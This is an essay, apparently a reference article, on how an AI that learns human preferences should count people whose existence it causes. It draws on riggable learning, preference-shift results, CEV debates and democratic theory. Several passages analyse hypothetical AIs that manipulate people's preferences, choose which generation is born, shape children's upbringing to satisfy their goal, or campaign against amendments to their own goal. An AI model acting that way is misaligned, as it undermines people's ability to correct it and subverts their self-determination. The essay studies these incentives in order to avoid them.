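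Riggable learning can also leave an agent with less of what it is trying to get. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies whatever the child's goal turns out to be. The child asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor, even though asking the father would score higher by the standards of either career. They then put the example on a small grid, where a robot can pick up money or a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor". A robot that has asked nobody treats the two careers as equally likely, so it avoids both parents and goes straight to the money. It expects a score of 4.9 but gets −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it.

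An AI that foresaw a generation with wishes that were hard to satisfy would be in the robot's position. It could avoid hearing those wishes by preventing that generation from being born.

The AI can change who is born without rigging the goal. When it moved Marta's shift, she had a son instead of a daughter, but the AI had no idea which of them would prefer the forest. If its actions change who is born only in ways it can't predict, it should expect the same preferences from the next generation whichever action it takes. It rigs the goal when it can predict how its actions will affect those preferences, as it can with housing and schools.

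### What the envelope says about Ines

Armstrong and colleagues also define a stronger property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. For example, if the child knows that its parents agree, asking either of them reveals what both think.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. The paper describes a chess player that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it swaps them, its goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the player will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

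Their method for making any learning process uninfluenceable will look familiar. If we tell an AI to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If we tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written there had we never turned it on, writing its own message achieves nothing. In symbols, the designers choose a default policy $\pi$, and the goal in an environment $\mu$ is

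$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho).$$

This method takes the histories that would follow if the AI kept to the default policy, finds the goal that the original learning process would have returned after each, and averages those goals, weighted by the probability of each history. The AI may be unsure which environment it is in and can keep learning about it, but its actions don't change what the default policy would have led to there. If the default is never to act and the learning process surveys the population, the result is the running anchor.

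The parents in the paper exist whatever the child does. The paper doesn't cover people who exist only if the agent departs from its default, so what follows extends its formula. For someone like Ines, the answer depends on which question the original learning process is meant to answer.

If the process is to survey everyone alive in year forty and add up their answers, the formula returns a definite goal and leaves Ines out, as the running anchor does.

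Now suppose the process is "ask Ines". A learning process must, by definition, return something after every complete history, including those in which she never lived, so the designers have to supply an answer for her absence. Armstrong and colleagues do something similar when they tell their robot to treat both careers as equally likely if it has asked nobody. Ines is absent from practically every default history, so the formula returns the designers' answer with near certainty. If they wrote "50% for the dam, 50% against", that remains her contribution however strongly she objects.

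The default can be an action, as in the grid experiments, where the AI walks straight to the mother by default. Designers could choose a default in which the AI runs the valley in some simple way and Ines's parents meet. But once the AI does anything better than that default, different people are born in the valley, and they are missing from the default history.

As with reward lock-in, an AI with an uninfluenceable goal can still have a reason to influence people. If people in the baseline valley would want their successors to love the river, an anchored AI has a reason to raise Ines to love it.

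### Measuring influence against inaction

Carroll and colleagues, who described the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, compare eight notions of alignment for a person whose preferences change. They say that a policy influences someone if it makes her preferences develop differently than they would have under an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. That comparison works for Bob but not for Ines, because her preferences would not have developed at all under inaction.

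The mixed rule scores each missing person's life by her preferences at the time. This is the objective that rewards exposing Bob to conspiracy theories, and Carroll and colleagues prove that the problem is general. In a simplified model, a person has one of two reward functions, and a single irreversible action switches her from the first to the second. If the AI can get a higher long-run average reward after the switch than without it, every optimal policy makes the switch, provided the AI plans far enough ahead. Replacing one generation with another is also irreversible. On the island, the better generation scores 860 and the other 552, so an AI that plans far enough ahead has the same kind of reason to choose the better one.

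Their closest equivalent to the running anchor is called natural shifts reward. The AI maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

so it scores each step by the cognitive states $\theta$ the person might have had by then if the AI had stayed idle. This allows for change that would have come anyway, but it gives up on the AI's helping anyone to improve on that. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life if he had it. Left alone, he would never try. The AI pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because the Derek whose preferences count still longs for it.

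Another of the paper's notions, constrained real-time reward, serves a person's current preferences but permits only policies under which those preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This is very restrictive even for a single user, and inaction is the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples. The paper suggests applying the model to a society by letting the changing reward function stand for the combined preferences of the society's members. Births would then become a source of influence, because a new generation changes those combined preferences. Almost anything an AI with this constraint did for a society would risk changing what the next generation wants.

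Researchers have since considered influence on whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists generational change, along with cultural drift and sudden changes in the environment, among the reasons values change. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI's actions change the values by which people later judge it. His example is that people who deal with AI systems every day may gradually become more accepting of AI agency. Choosing which people are born would also shift the target, and could do so even if no individual ever changed her mind.

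### Four demands that can't all hold

The mixed rule's trouble comes from a conflict between four demands that each seem reasonable. The derivation is original to this reference.

1. Everyone who comes to exist counts.
2. Each person counts by her own preferences.
3. Nobody counts who never exists.
4. The goal does not depend on what the AI does.

Suppose the AI can follow course $a$ or course $b$, and let $P_a$ and $P_b$ be the people who would exist under each. If it follows $a$, everyone in $P_a$ has to count and nobody else may, so the counted group is exactly $P_a$. Since these people count by their own preferences, the goal is the sum of $V_i$ over $P_a$. By the same steps, the goal under $b$ is the sum over $P_b$. If the goal doesn't depend on what the AI does, then

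$$\sum_{i\in P_a}V_i=\sum_{i\in P_b}V_i$$

for every pair of courses open to the AI. Nothing makes this true except coincidence. On the island, one possible generation leads to 86–44 for the forest and the other to 92–38 for the harbour.

The argument applies to any method of combining preferences that responds to what people want, not just to adding them up, because any such method will give different results for populations that want sufficiently different things. Even if upbringing had no effect on what people want, the AI would still change the goal by changing who was born. The conflict disappears only on questions where every possible generation would want the same thing.

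Each rule considered so far gives up at least one of the demands.

| Whose preferences count | Everyone who exists counts | By her own preferences | Nobody counts who never exists | The AI can't affect the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive at switch-on | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The whole baseline population | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared people still living | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The mixed rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
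| The whole actual population | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone alive in either world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone alive at switch-on, plus newcomers with that group's average view | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone who could exist under any action | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The rule that gives newcomers the average view of the people alive at switch-on shows why it matters that people count by their own preferences. Adding that average for any number of newcomers never changes which policy ranks highest, so the AI would act exactly as it does under the snapshot anchor, even though Ines would be counted.

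Designers could instead weaken the demand that the goal not depend on what the AI does, and require only that the process be unriggable, so that the AI can't predictably push the goal in any direction. All four demands would then be compatible in a world where the AI affected births only by accident. But an AI that governs people can hardly avoid predictably affecting how they live and bring up children.

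### Could the AI count everyone who might exist?

If the AI counts everyone who could exist under any course of action open to it, it gives up only the demand that nobody counts who never exists. Its goal stays the same whatever it does, because taking one course doesn't change which courses it had to begin with. Ines counts, and so do all the people who would have lived in her place. The goal would be something like

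$$U(w)=\sum_a q_a\sum_{i\in P_a}V_i^a(w),$$

where $V_i^a$ stands for the preferences person $i$ would have under course $a$, and $q_a$ is a weight the designers give to that course. If Ines could have had several upbringings, she enters once for each of them, so "her own preferences" has to mean all the preferences she could have had.

The weights can't be the probabilities that the AI will take each course, since the goal would then depend on the AI again. Equal weights don't work well either, because whoever decides how to divide up the AI's options can then influence the goal, even though the AI can't. If the AI can paint a new school in any of forty colours, building the school counts as forty courses instead of one, and the children who would attend it count forty times.

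The number of possible people is also enormous. Each parent can pass on about 8.4 million combinations of chromosomes, so a single couple could have some 70 trillion genetically different children, even before chromosomes exchange segments. That is about 70 times the number of copies Dr. Evil needed to outvote the world. Ines's objection to the dam would carry almost no weight among the opinions of all the people who might have been born instead of her.

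A commenter on Dai's story raised the same possibility, asking why CEV should consult only humans who exist. Dai replied that the designers would need a definition that picked out human minds from all possible minds. If they defined a human as any mind close enough to some prototype, the choice of prototype would determine the result. If they used the average of existing humans as the prototype, Dr. Evil could shift it with his copies. Another commenter said that for every possible human mind there is another with the opposite wishes, unless the definition of "human" restricts what people can want. If all these minds had equal weight, each pair would cancel out and the AI would have no goal.

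One of the eight notions of alignment avoids weights by giving every possible set of preferences a veto. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta,$$

meaning that no cognitive state the person could reach would rate the policy below inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it couldn't improve for some states without making it worse for others. The authors designed this for one person's possible selves. Applied to a population, $\Theta$ would include the preferences of everyone who could exist, so Ines would have a real say, and the AI couldn't remove her veto by preventing her birth. But so would every possible islander who wanted things left as they were. If the forest survives when the AI does nothing, one possible person who loves it is enough to stop the harbour,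 even if all 130 people on the island want one. The paper warns that inaction may be the only policy that passes, as it is in Bob's case.

### Doesn't every generation shape the next?

A defender of the mixed rule can question whether the AI's influence is so objectionable, because if influence disqualified a preference, nobody's preferences would count. Nobody chooses her own upbringing, and Rosa's parents shaped what she wanted as surely as the AI shaped what Ines wants. Parents, teachers and advertisers have also influenced people in the baseline world.

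Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence for this reply in *Constructive Alignment*. Large surveys across countries show that values differ between generations, and that these differences correlate with economic security and stable institutions. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that conditions early in life shape people's values, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. Many institutions also shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Few people think a child should grow up without any such influence.

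The same point came up about populations in the discussion of Dr. Evil. One commenter considered defining CEV by the people alive in 2000, but asked why this would be fair to groups that had grown more slowly since 1900, and why Dr. Evil's trillion copies should be less legitimate than the earlier population gains of other groups. Another suggested that the AI should ignore deliberate changes. Someone replied that nobody proposes adding a few million Carthaginians to make up for those Rome wiped out.

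I think the reply succeeds against anyone who would dismiss Ines's objection simply because the AI affected her childhood.

That leaves open which influences are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in a person's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore, and holds that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. Carroll and colleagues give a reason to expect no formula for telling them apart. When they keep the mathematics of Bob's case but change the story around it, the same influence can seem desirable.

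Kanwal and Tran propose standards for how preferences develop. Among other things, people should endorse the result on reflection, and the process should rest on good evidence and limit manipulation. Suppose the AI can meet all of these standards with either of two schools. One teaches the island's children about its wildlife and fishing, and the other about shipping and engineering. Both teach only true things, and graduates of both are later grateful for their education. If 64 of the first school's 80 graduates want the forest, and 64 of the second school's 80 graduates want the harbour, then the AI decides the future of the bay by choosing the school, without using illegitimate influence on anyone.

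Even a perfect account of legitimate upbringing wouldn't fix the mixed rule. Parents who teach their daughter to love the forest may be pleased when she does, but her opinion doesn't determine whether they have done their job. The mixed rule judges the AI by the opinions of the people whose education it influences, so the AI gains by choosing whichever honest education produces people who are easier to satisfy.

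Elected governments come closer to the AI's position, since they run schools and later ask the graduates for votes. Democracies tolerate this partly because no government is the only influence on children. Parents contradict the teachers, rival parties promise different schools, and a government may be out of office long before its pupils can vote. An AI that governed for fifty years could plan for the time when its pupils' preferences would set its goal, and by then more than half the population might never have lived under any other government.

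## Does the anchoring disenfranchise future generations?

Under the mixed rule, Ines has a say about the dam, but the AI can gain by shaping what she says. Anchoring removes that incentive by ignoring her opinions, which leaves her living under a government she can't influence. If the AI's effects on births spread quickly, most people alive would be in her position about forty years after the AI was switched on.

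Suppose Ines comes to love the dam. The AI's goal would stay the same, even if every missing person changed their mind at once. The objection to anchoring is that most living people will eventually be subject to a goal that none of their preferences helped to set.

Older people have less influence than one might expect. Ines's mother, Rosa, was alive at switch-on, but under a snapshot anchor without reflection, nothing she has learned since can change the AI's goal. Under a running anchor, the AI disregards her present opinion wherever it differs from her baseline one. Nobody alive can steer the AI by changing her mind, so in that respect anchoring treats everyone alike. But the AI will look after much of what Rosa cares about because her values are part of its goal, and Ines's values never were.

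### Being served and having a say

An AI can serve people's interests without giving them any say. Suppose the island's original hundred inhabitants wanted whoever lived there later to be healthy and prosperous. An AI with a snapshot anchor builds clinics and good schools, and the eighty newcomers live better than anyone in the baseline world. Sixty-four of them want the harbour, but the AI keeps the forest because the original hundred preferred it by 52 to 48. It would keep the forest even if all eighty newcomers wanted the harbour.

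The newcomers may live well, but they lack a say. According to *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017), having a say lets people decide together how to live, and also lets them reduce the risks they face. If the AI serves the newcomers well, they need protection from risk less urgently, but the AI could still be wrong about what serves them. It might infer from the original inhabitants that islanders live by fishing, when most newcomers live by trade. Without a vote, the newcomers could not correct that mistake themselves and would have to hope that the AI noticed it. Even if the AI never made a mistake, the newcomers would not be deciding how to live, and they could object to that, just as an adult can object to having a guardian who manages her money perfectly.

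The original hundred might have wanted later islanders to decide about the bay for themselves. An AI anchored to the hundred would then build the harbour because the newcomers want it. Its actions would depend on the newcomers' opinions, though its goal would not. But the newcomers would have only as much influence as the hundred had chosen to give them, and could not get more by asking. The AI would also have a reason to shape their wishes again, since it would do well by the hundred's standard whenever the newcomers got what they wanted. To rule this out, the hundred would also have to want the AI not to shape those wishes.

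In *Intergenerational Legitimacy*, Emmelhainz argues that democracy becomes more complete when experts represent the interests of future generations. Such representation may be the best anyone can do for those generations before they exist. But an anchored AI would still be judging Ines's interests on her behalf when she was forty and could speak for herself.

### Who should have a say in a decision?

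The all-affected principle in democratic theory seems to support Ines. Under this principle, anyone whom a collective decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024) say in *The All-Affected Principle* that many people find it attractive because it is so simple.

The principle is an answer to the boundary problem, the problem of who belongs to the group that decides. Arrhenius notes that theorists had written very little about this before Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan. Whelan thought that democratic theory could not solve it, because a group can't vote on its own membership until it has members. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), Tännsjö accepts Arrhenius's reply that a theory can still state an ideal, and that a political system can come more or less close to it however the system began.

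The political theorist Robert Goodin also argues, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), that who is affected depends on what the group decides. If the AI builds the dam, people in the valley lose their homes, but if it puts wind turbines off the coast instead, some fishermen lose their fishing grounds. Nobody can list the people affected until someone has made the decision, but the decision may depend on who is on the list. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that we then can't use the principle to draw boundaries between groups, which was its original purpose.

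For an AI that changes who is born, the expansive reading could include everyone who might exist under any course of action. Ines's vote would again count for almost nothing among the votes of all the people who might have been born instead of her. Whether those people belong on the list depends on whether never being born counts as being affected. Tännsjö thinks it doesn't, because people who never exist have no situation for a decision to make better or worse.

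*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* also points out that the principle can be a reason to exclude people. If a decision doesn't affect someone, the principle gives her no claim to influence it. Applied to the island thirty years after switch-on, this is an objection to both anchors. Both include only fifty of the 130 people who actually live beside the bay, and the others they include are dead or never exist.

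Tännsjö prefers a version in which a person's influence depends on how much she has at stake. He suggests measuring her stake as the largest difference, for her, between the possible outcomes. In symbols, with $v_i(a)$ for how good outcome $a$ is for person $i$,

$$s_i=\max_{a,b}\bigl(v_i(a)-v_i(b)\bigr).$$

Suppose Ines's life would be worth 8 if the river ran free and 3 if the dam flooded her home, so her stake in the dam is 5. The life of someone in a distant city would be worth 7.1 with the dam's electricity and 7 without it, so their stake is 0.1. If influence is proportional to stakes, Ines should have fifty times as much say about the dam as the person in the city. But she has no stake in whether anyone switches the AI on, because she doesn't exist in one of those outcomes, so it has no value for her to compare with the other.

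### Before birth and after it

Tännsjö uses that gap to defend the principle. He sets out an argument against it with three premises: everyone whom a decision affects should take part in making it, ordinary political decisions affect future people, and there is no way to include future people. If all three are true, the principle is impossible to satisfy.

Some theorists have responded by proposing seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö objects that these would not be representatives in the usual political sense, because the people they speak for could never hold them to account. He instead denies that major political decisions affect people several generations ahead, because those people owe their existence to the decisions. The nonidentity problem rests on the same reasoning.

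Tännsjö considers the objection that future people, whoever they turn out to be, share an interest in our disposing of nuclear waste safely, and he calls it a fallacy. He argues that anyone who has a life worth living because we were careless must be glad that we were, and he doesn't believe a group can have an interest that none of its members has. He still thinks carelessness would be wrong, but he explains this by a principle such as maximising total well-being rather than by the interests of the people who will live with the waste.

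Heyward (2008) also examined whether the principle can cover future people, and philosophers still disagree about it. *Public deliberation and the inclusion of future generations* identifies both nonidentity and pluralism as obstacles to representing future people. They are likely to disagree with one another, so no single representative could speak for all of them.

These obstacles are much less serious once the people exist. When the AI considers the dam, Ines is forty and will exist whatever it decides, so the decision affects her even in Tännsjö's narrow sense. The AI can also ask her which side of a future disagreement she would take, so nobody has to guess.

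The designers could answer that the important decision was their choice of the AI's goal before Ines was born, and that the AI is only applying it. But suppose a parliament passed a law in 1900 denying the vote to everyone born afterwards. By 1950, perhaps hardly any of those people would have existed without the law. An official who turned a woman away from a polling station could say that he was only applying the law, but his refusal would still affect her. The AI is in the official's position each time it makes a decision without counting Ines.

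For moral decisions about the future, Tännsjö suggests treating democracy as a way of finding the right answer rather than of adding up interests. He appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies when voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and over 99.9% of the time with 1,001.

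On this view, being affected by the dam does not in itself give Ines a claim to a vote. Leaving her out is a mistake only if it makes a wrong decision more likely. With about eight billion people already in the count, more voters would barely improve its accuracy, but better-informed voters might improve it a lot. The people alive at switch-on never saw the valley as it would be seventy years later, and they could easily share a mistaken picture of it.

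### Can Ines complain about a rule she owes her life to?

Designers might try to dismiss the charge by pointing out that Ines exists only because the AI acted. Partridge restates Thomas Schwartz's version of the nonidentity argument, according to which later generations will have no cause to praise or blame us for our policies. Ines could seem to be in the same position, because the AI would probably not have sent her father to the valley if it had followed a different goal.

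Some philosophers accept the conclusions of such arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Boonin (2014) holds that it isn't wrong to make a choice like Depletion, or to conceive a child under a contract to hand it over as a slave, if the resulting lives are worth living and nobody else is worse off. He thinks this seems so hard to believe because, when people live badly, someone has usually made them worse off, and we react the same way to unusual cases where nobody has. But people who keep the difference between these cases firmly in mind still think Depletion is wrong, which the encyclopedia gives as a reason to doubt his explanation.

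Even if Boonin is right, his view does not excuse everything that happens after a person is born. The enslaved child may exist only because of the contract, but her owner could free her at twenty without undoing her existence. Likewise, Ines owes her existence to what the AI did before her conception, not to its ignoring her at forty. If someone can still change the rule, she can ask them to.

If the designers made the goal impossible to change, their only choice came before Ines was born, and the appeal to her existence is harder to dismiss. She could still reply that they wronged her by creating a government that would deny her a right, even though they did not make her worse off.

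James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can wrong someone without making them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saves Smith's life, but it still violates his right not to face racial discrimination.

Parfit doubts that rights can fully explain what is wrong in nonidentity cases, because people can waive them. In his example, a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man wrote angrily to *The Times*. The man's mother had been fourteen when he was born. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and found it outrageous to suggest that it would have been better if he had never been born. If someone said that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could answer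 that he waived it. Parfit compares this to a man who has a right to privacy but proposes marriage to someone, who doesn't violate that right by accepting.

The letter-writer had to accept his mother's age as part of the only life he could have had. Ines isn't in that position if the rule can still change, because she can have both her life and a say. She can be glad that the AI acted and still refuse to waive her right to be heard about the dam. If the goal can't change, her case is closer to his, and some missing people might well waive the right. Parfit concedes that we can't assume everyone would, and that an appeal to rights may therefore provide some objection.

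The claim that it is wrong to create anyone whose rights will go unfulfilled may prove too much. It implies that Rosa and Emil wronged Ines by having her under an AI that would not count her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem with the example of an enslaved couple whose children are certain to be born into slavery. It seems implausible that the couple does wrong by having a child.

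One response is that the wrong is exploitation, in which existing people treat future people unfairly for their own benefit. Ines's parents gain nothing from her lack of a say, but the people alive at switch-on might gain a great deal, since under the snapshot anchor the AI follows their preferences indefinitely. However, if they chose that anchor only to protect everyone from manipulation, it would be harder to accuse them of exploiting anyone.

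### Is being left out a harm?

If harm means leaving someone worse off, we can't find it by comparing Ines's life with the baseline world, where she doesn't exist. She would almost certainly not exist either if the designers had chosen a different counting rule at the start, because the AI would have acted differently from then on. But we can compare how her life will go if the AI continues not to count her with how it would go if the AI began to count her this morning, because she exists in both cases.

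But that comparison may reveal no harm, because adding one opinion to billions would almost never change a decision. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. Hardly any of them would have changed a result with a single vote, but that doesn't mean the ban did them no wrong.

Excluding a whole group can make more difference than excluding one person. If the AI on the snapshot anchor added the eighty newcomers to its original hundred, the harbour would win by 112 to 68. The 64 newcomers who want it might all be better off, even though adding any one of them alone would not have changed the result. But the AI may know that the harbour would soon silt up and leave them poorer. Excluding them would then protect them from a bad decision, and the comparison would show no harm to them.

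Some philosophers think a person can be harmed without being worse off. In Seana Shiffrin's example, a gold bar given as a gift falls from the sky and hits the recipient on the head. The gold more than makes up for the injury, but the injury is still a harm. Elizabeth Harman counts pain, disease and disability as harms even when the person could not have existed without them. These accounts can explain the harm in painful lives, but they don't obviously apply to the newcomers, who are healthy and comfortable. Applying them would take a separate argument that having no say is a bad condition to be in, like pain or disease.

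The exclusion seems easier to call unfair than harmful. Sixty years after the AI is switched on, a seventy-year-old's preferences count but her fifty-year-old neighbour's do not, although both live under the same AI. The charge of unfairness compares two living people, so it doesn't matter whether either could have existed without the AI.

According to Woodward, racial discrimination, as in Smith's case, is wrong partly because it stigmatises people. The AI, by contrast, excludes the younger neighbour because it could have influenced all her preferences, not out of contempt. That is a real reason, and it makes the exclusion less insulting, but the AI still makes decisions about her life without her.

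Exclusion may also partly protect her from manipulation, just as nobody bothers to bribe a person who can't vote. But when candidates bribe voters, democracies punish the bribery without taking away the voters' right to vote.

### Why does CEV count only people who are alive?

Arbital defends basing CEV on "the people who are still alive" partly because people who disagree about nearly everything else could settle on that group as an obvious choice. This makes it a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. The living are also the people who can object or withdraw their support, and they can choose to give weight to others.

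The entry also gives two reasons for leaving animals out. We might be wrong to think they deserve weight, and we might regret including their wishes once we learned what those wishes were. But it admits that the same reasons could justify counting only the people who built the AI. The rest of humanity differs from animals in being able to support the project, allow it to go ahead, or become angry with those who take over the world without regard for fairness. The case for counting all living people and no one else therefore depends heavily on who takes part in politics.

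No missing people take part in politics on the first day, but sixty years later they are most of those who do. On the island after thirty years, "the people who are still alive" means the 130 residents, while the snapshot anchor still uses a list of a hundred people, half of whom are dead. The aim of including everyone who can object is a reason to list the living on the first day and to replace that list later.

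Infants and uncontacted tribes can't take part in politics either, yet CEV counts them because they will be present in the future. Arbital adds that their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out. Ines will also be present for decades, and Rosa might well take offence on her behalf. A baby born the day before switch-on counts and one conceived a month later doesn't, though they will live through almost the same years.

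Unlike Ines, the first baby exists when the AI starts, but it has no opinions about dams. Yudkowsky points out that the mind of a six-month-old contains no plan to become an adult, and he worries that extrapolating an infant's wishes alone could produce a strange kind of super-infant. To count the baby as the adult it would become, the AI has to assume something about how the baby grows up. If designers are willing to make that assumption for an infant, they can't exclude Ines merely because she had no opinions on the first day.

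The best defense of CEV is that the people it counts can choose to include others. Yudkowsky intends CEV as a starting point that can rewrite itself. It would begin with "humanity's billions as they exist today", and the majority could extend citizenship to others in the next version. He gives chimpanzees as an example. People would probably be more willing to include their own grandchildren, so this defense is more convincing for people left out of the first version than for animals.

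But it leaves the missing people dependent on a decision they have no part in. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80% of humanity wanted one thing and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the rest. Since even people who are counted could lose their influence, the missing people have no guarantee of getting any.

### Moret's wider group

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that designers should not rely on the people already counted to care about everyone else. He imagines versions of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that count only the head of the laboratory that builds the AI, or only men. On reflection, these people might care about everyone else as much as about themselves. But if we could count everyone, we would still reject both versions, because the risk that these people wouldn't care enough is too great.

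Moret applies the same reasoning to animals and possible digital minds. He proposes that the AI do what all present and future sentient beings would agree on if they had much longer to think under better conditions. He worries mainly that an AI that counted only humans might allow suffering on an enormous scale if those humans cared too little about other minds.

This concern is weaker for missing people. Moret says that humans tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and missing people are the children and grandchildren of people in the counted group. An AI anchored to the first generation would probably serve them much better than it would serve animals. But his examples still support the complaint about having no say. Women could object to a version of CEV that counted only men, even if the men were generous.

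Moret also has to decide how to include beings who don't exist yet. He rejects having the AI serve whoever it expects to exist after it acts, because the AI could then create huge numbers of digital minds with wishes that are easy to satisfy. Under his rule, the AI serves those who exist at the time of each decision. When new beings begin to exist, it adds their extrapolated wishes before deciding again. Ines would count from birth, so she would count when the AI considered the dam.

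The rule removes one reason for the AI to manipulate the population. The AI judges each action by the wishes of those who already exist, so it gains nothing from creating people who are easy to please unless existing people want them. Moret thinks existing people would not want them, because on reflection they would understand that the new minds would also help to direct the AI.

But the same understanding could lead them to entrench their own preferences. Suppose the 130 islanders still favour the harbour by 92 to 38 after reflection, and that this is enough agreement for the AI to act on. The AI foresees that a later generation of forest lovers would want it to tear the harbour down. That would be a loss by the standard it uses now, so it has a reason to raise children to love the harbour, or to discourage births in families that love the forest. The present islanders might approve. Although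 Moret's rule gives each generation a say, it also lets that generation influence what the next one will prefer.

### The past's veto and the power to amend

Yudkowsky considers whether CEV's programmers should look at the future it would produce before letting it begin, and asks, "But should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagines Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but most of them would still be disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky expects that something in a good future would horrify us too.

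He still takes seriously the idea of a check, such as a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI began. A snapshot anchor gives the first generation much more power than this, because its preferences determine what the AI does about every dam and harbour for as long as the AI runs. Ideal reflection might correct the prejudices of 1800, but the people of 2000 would still have to rely on what their predecessors would have concluded.

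Yudkowsky thinks that some key decisions rightly belong to people alive now, though "not beyond the rethinking of future generations". He also guesses that CEV's successor might include a bill of rights that binds every later system, even if humanity changes its mind. He would leave it out of the first version because he doesn't trust himself to write it. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

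Constitutions bind people who never agreed to them. No living American voted on the constitution of 1787, and Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity. The U.S. constitution originally barred amendments that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. If binding later generations were always wrong, these constitutions would be open to much the same objection as an anchored AI.

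But a constitution leaves most decisions to the living, who elect governments and pass laws on matters such as dams. They can also change most of the constitution. Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds majority in both houses, and it takes effect if three-quarters of the states ratify it. Americans have adopted 27 amendments. Thomas Jefferson thought even this was too little and that a constitution should expire with the generation that made it.

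Suppose all 130 of the island's residents come to want the harbour, including every survivor from the first day. An AI with a snapshot anchor without reflection still keeps the forest, because the original count was 52 to 48. An AI with a running anchor also keeps it, by 67 to 53. Even a unanimous population can't change the decision unless the counted people wanted later residents to have their way.

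*Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* describes democracy as taking turns at governing and being governed. People who accept a turn at governing also accept, in principle, that others will govern after them, including later generations. Under a snapshot anchor, the first generation's turn never ends, while under a running anchor the next turn goes to people who never exist.

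One remedy would be to let living people amend the AI's goal, as they can amend a constitution, but this could bring back the influence that led designers to consider anchoring. Unlike a constitution, an AI can run schools and campaign against amendments, so after governing people for decades it can affect which amendments they want.

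## Can later generations have a say without the AI choosing whom it answers to?

Five repairs would give later generations a say while trying to limit the AI's influence on what they ask for. None meets all four earlier demands: that everyone who comes to exist counts, that each person counts by her own preferences, that nobody else counts, and that the AI can't affect the goal.

| Repair | What it gives up | Evidence so far |
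|---|---|---|
| Renew the anchor at intervals | Newcomers wait to be counted, and the AI affects each new goal | Experience with human constitutions |
| Appoint people to speak for later generations | Newcomers don't count by their own preferences | Laboratory games and town workshops |
| Anchor to a range of values | Newcomers count only through values that earlier people held | A study of Americans using a related method |
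| Let the counted group admit newcomers | Newcomers need others' consent, and the AI can affect the goal once they have it | Argument only |
| Anchor only a few background rules | Newcomers have no say over those rules | Argument only |

Nobody appears to have tested any of the five on an AI model.

### A goal that expires

Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* that one generation has no right to bind another, because the earth belongs to the living, who may use it and take its income during their lifetimes. To calculate how long a law could last, he imagined a society in which the same number of people are born every year and die at the ages given in a French mortality table. Half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. Most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would then be dead, so he rounded up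 and concluded that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years."

He also considered the reply that later people could repeal a law they disliked. He answered that repeal would be as good as expiry only if the majority could always get its way, which factions, bribery and unequal representation prevent under every government.

Applied to an AI, Jefferson's proposal means taking a new snapshot every 19 years. The AI serves the people alive at switch-on until year 19, then the people alive in year 19, and so on. Designers would do better to fix the interval than to recalculate it from death rates, as Jefferson did. People live much longer now, so half of today's adults will probably still be alive in 35 years. If the AI cured the diseases of old age, the original majority might never die, and under his method the first snapshot would then never expire.

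Suppose the AI starts in mid-2025 and immediately changes nearly all births. Just before the first renewal, in 2044, the people left out would be roughly everyone under nineteen. On the UN projections used earlier, that is about 2.5 billion of 9.3 billion people, or 27%. Almost all of them would be too young to vote in an ordinary election, so the arrangement looks no worse than a democracy.

But a week-old baby who counts at a renewal has no opinion about dams. If the designers count only people who are at least eighteen on the day of the renewal, nobody under 37 counts just before the next one, which excludes about half the world's population. Renewing every four years would lower that age to 22 and the excluded share to roughly 30%.

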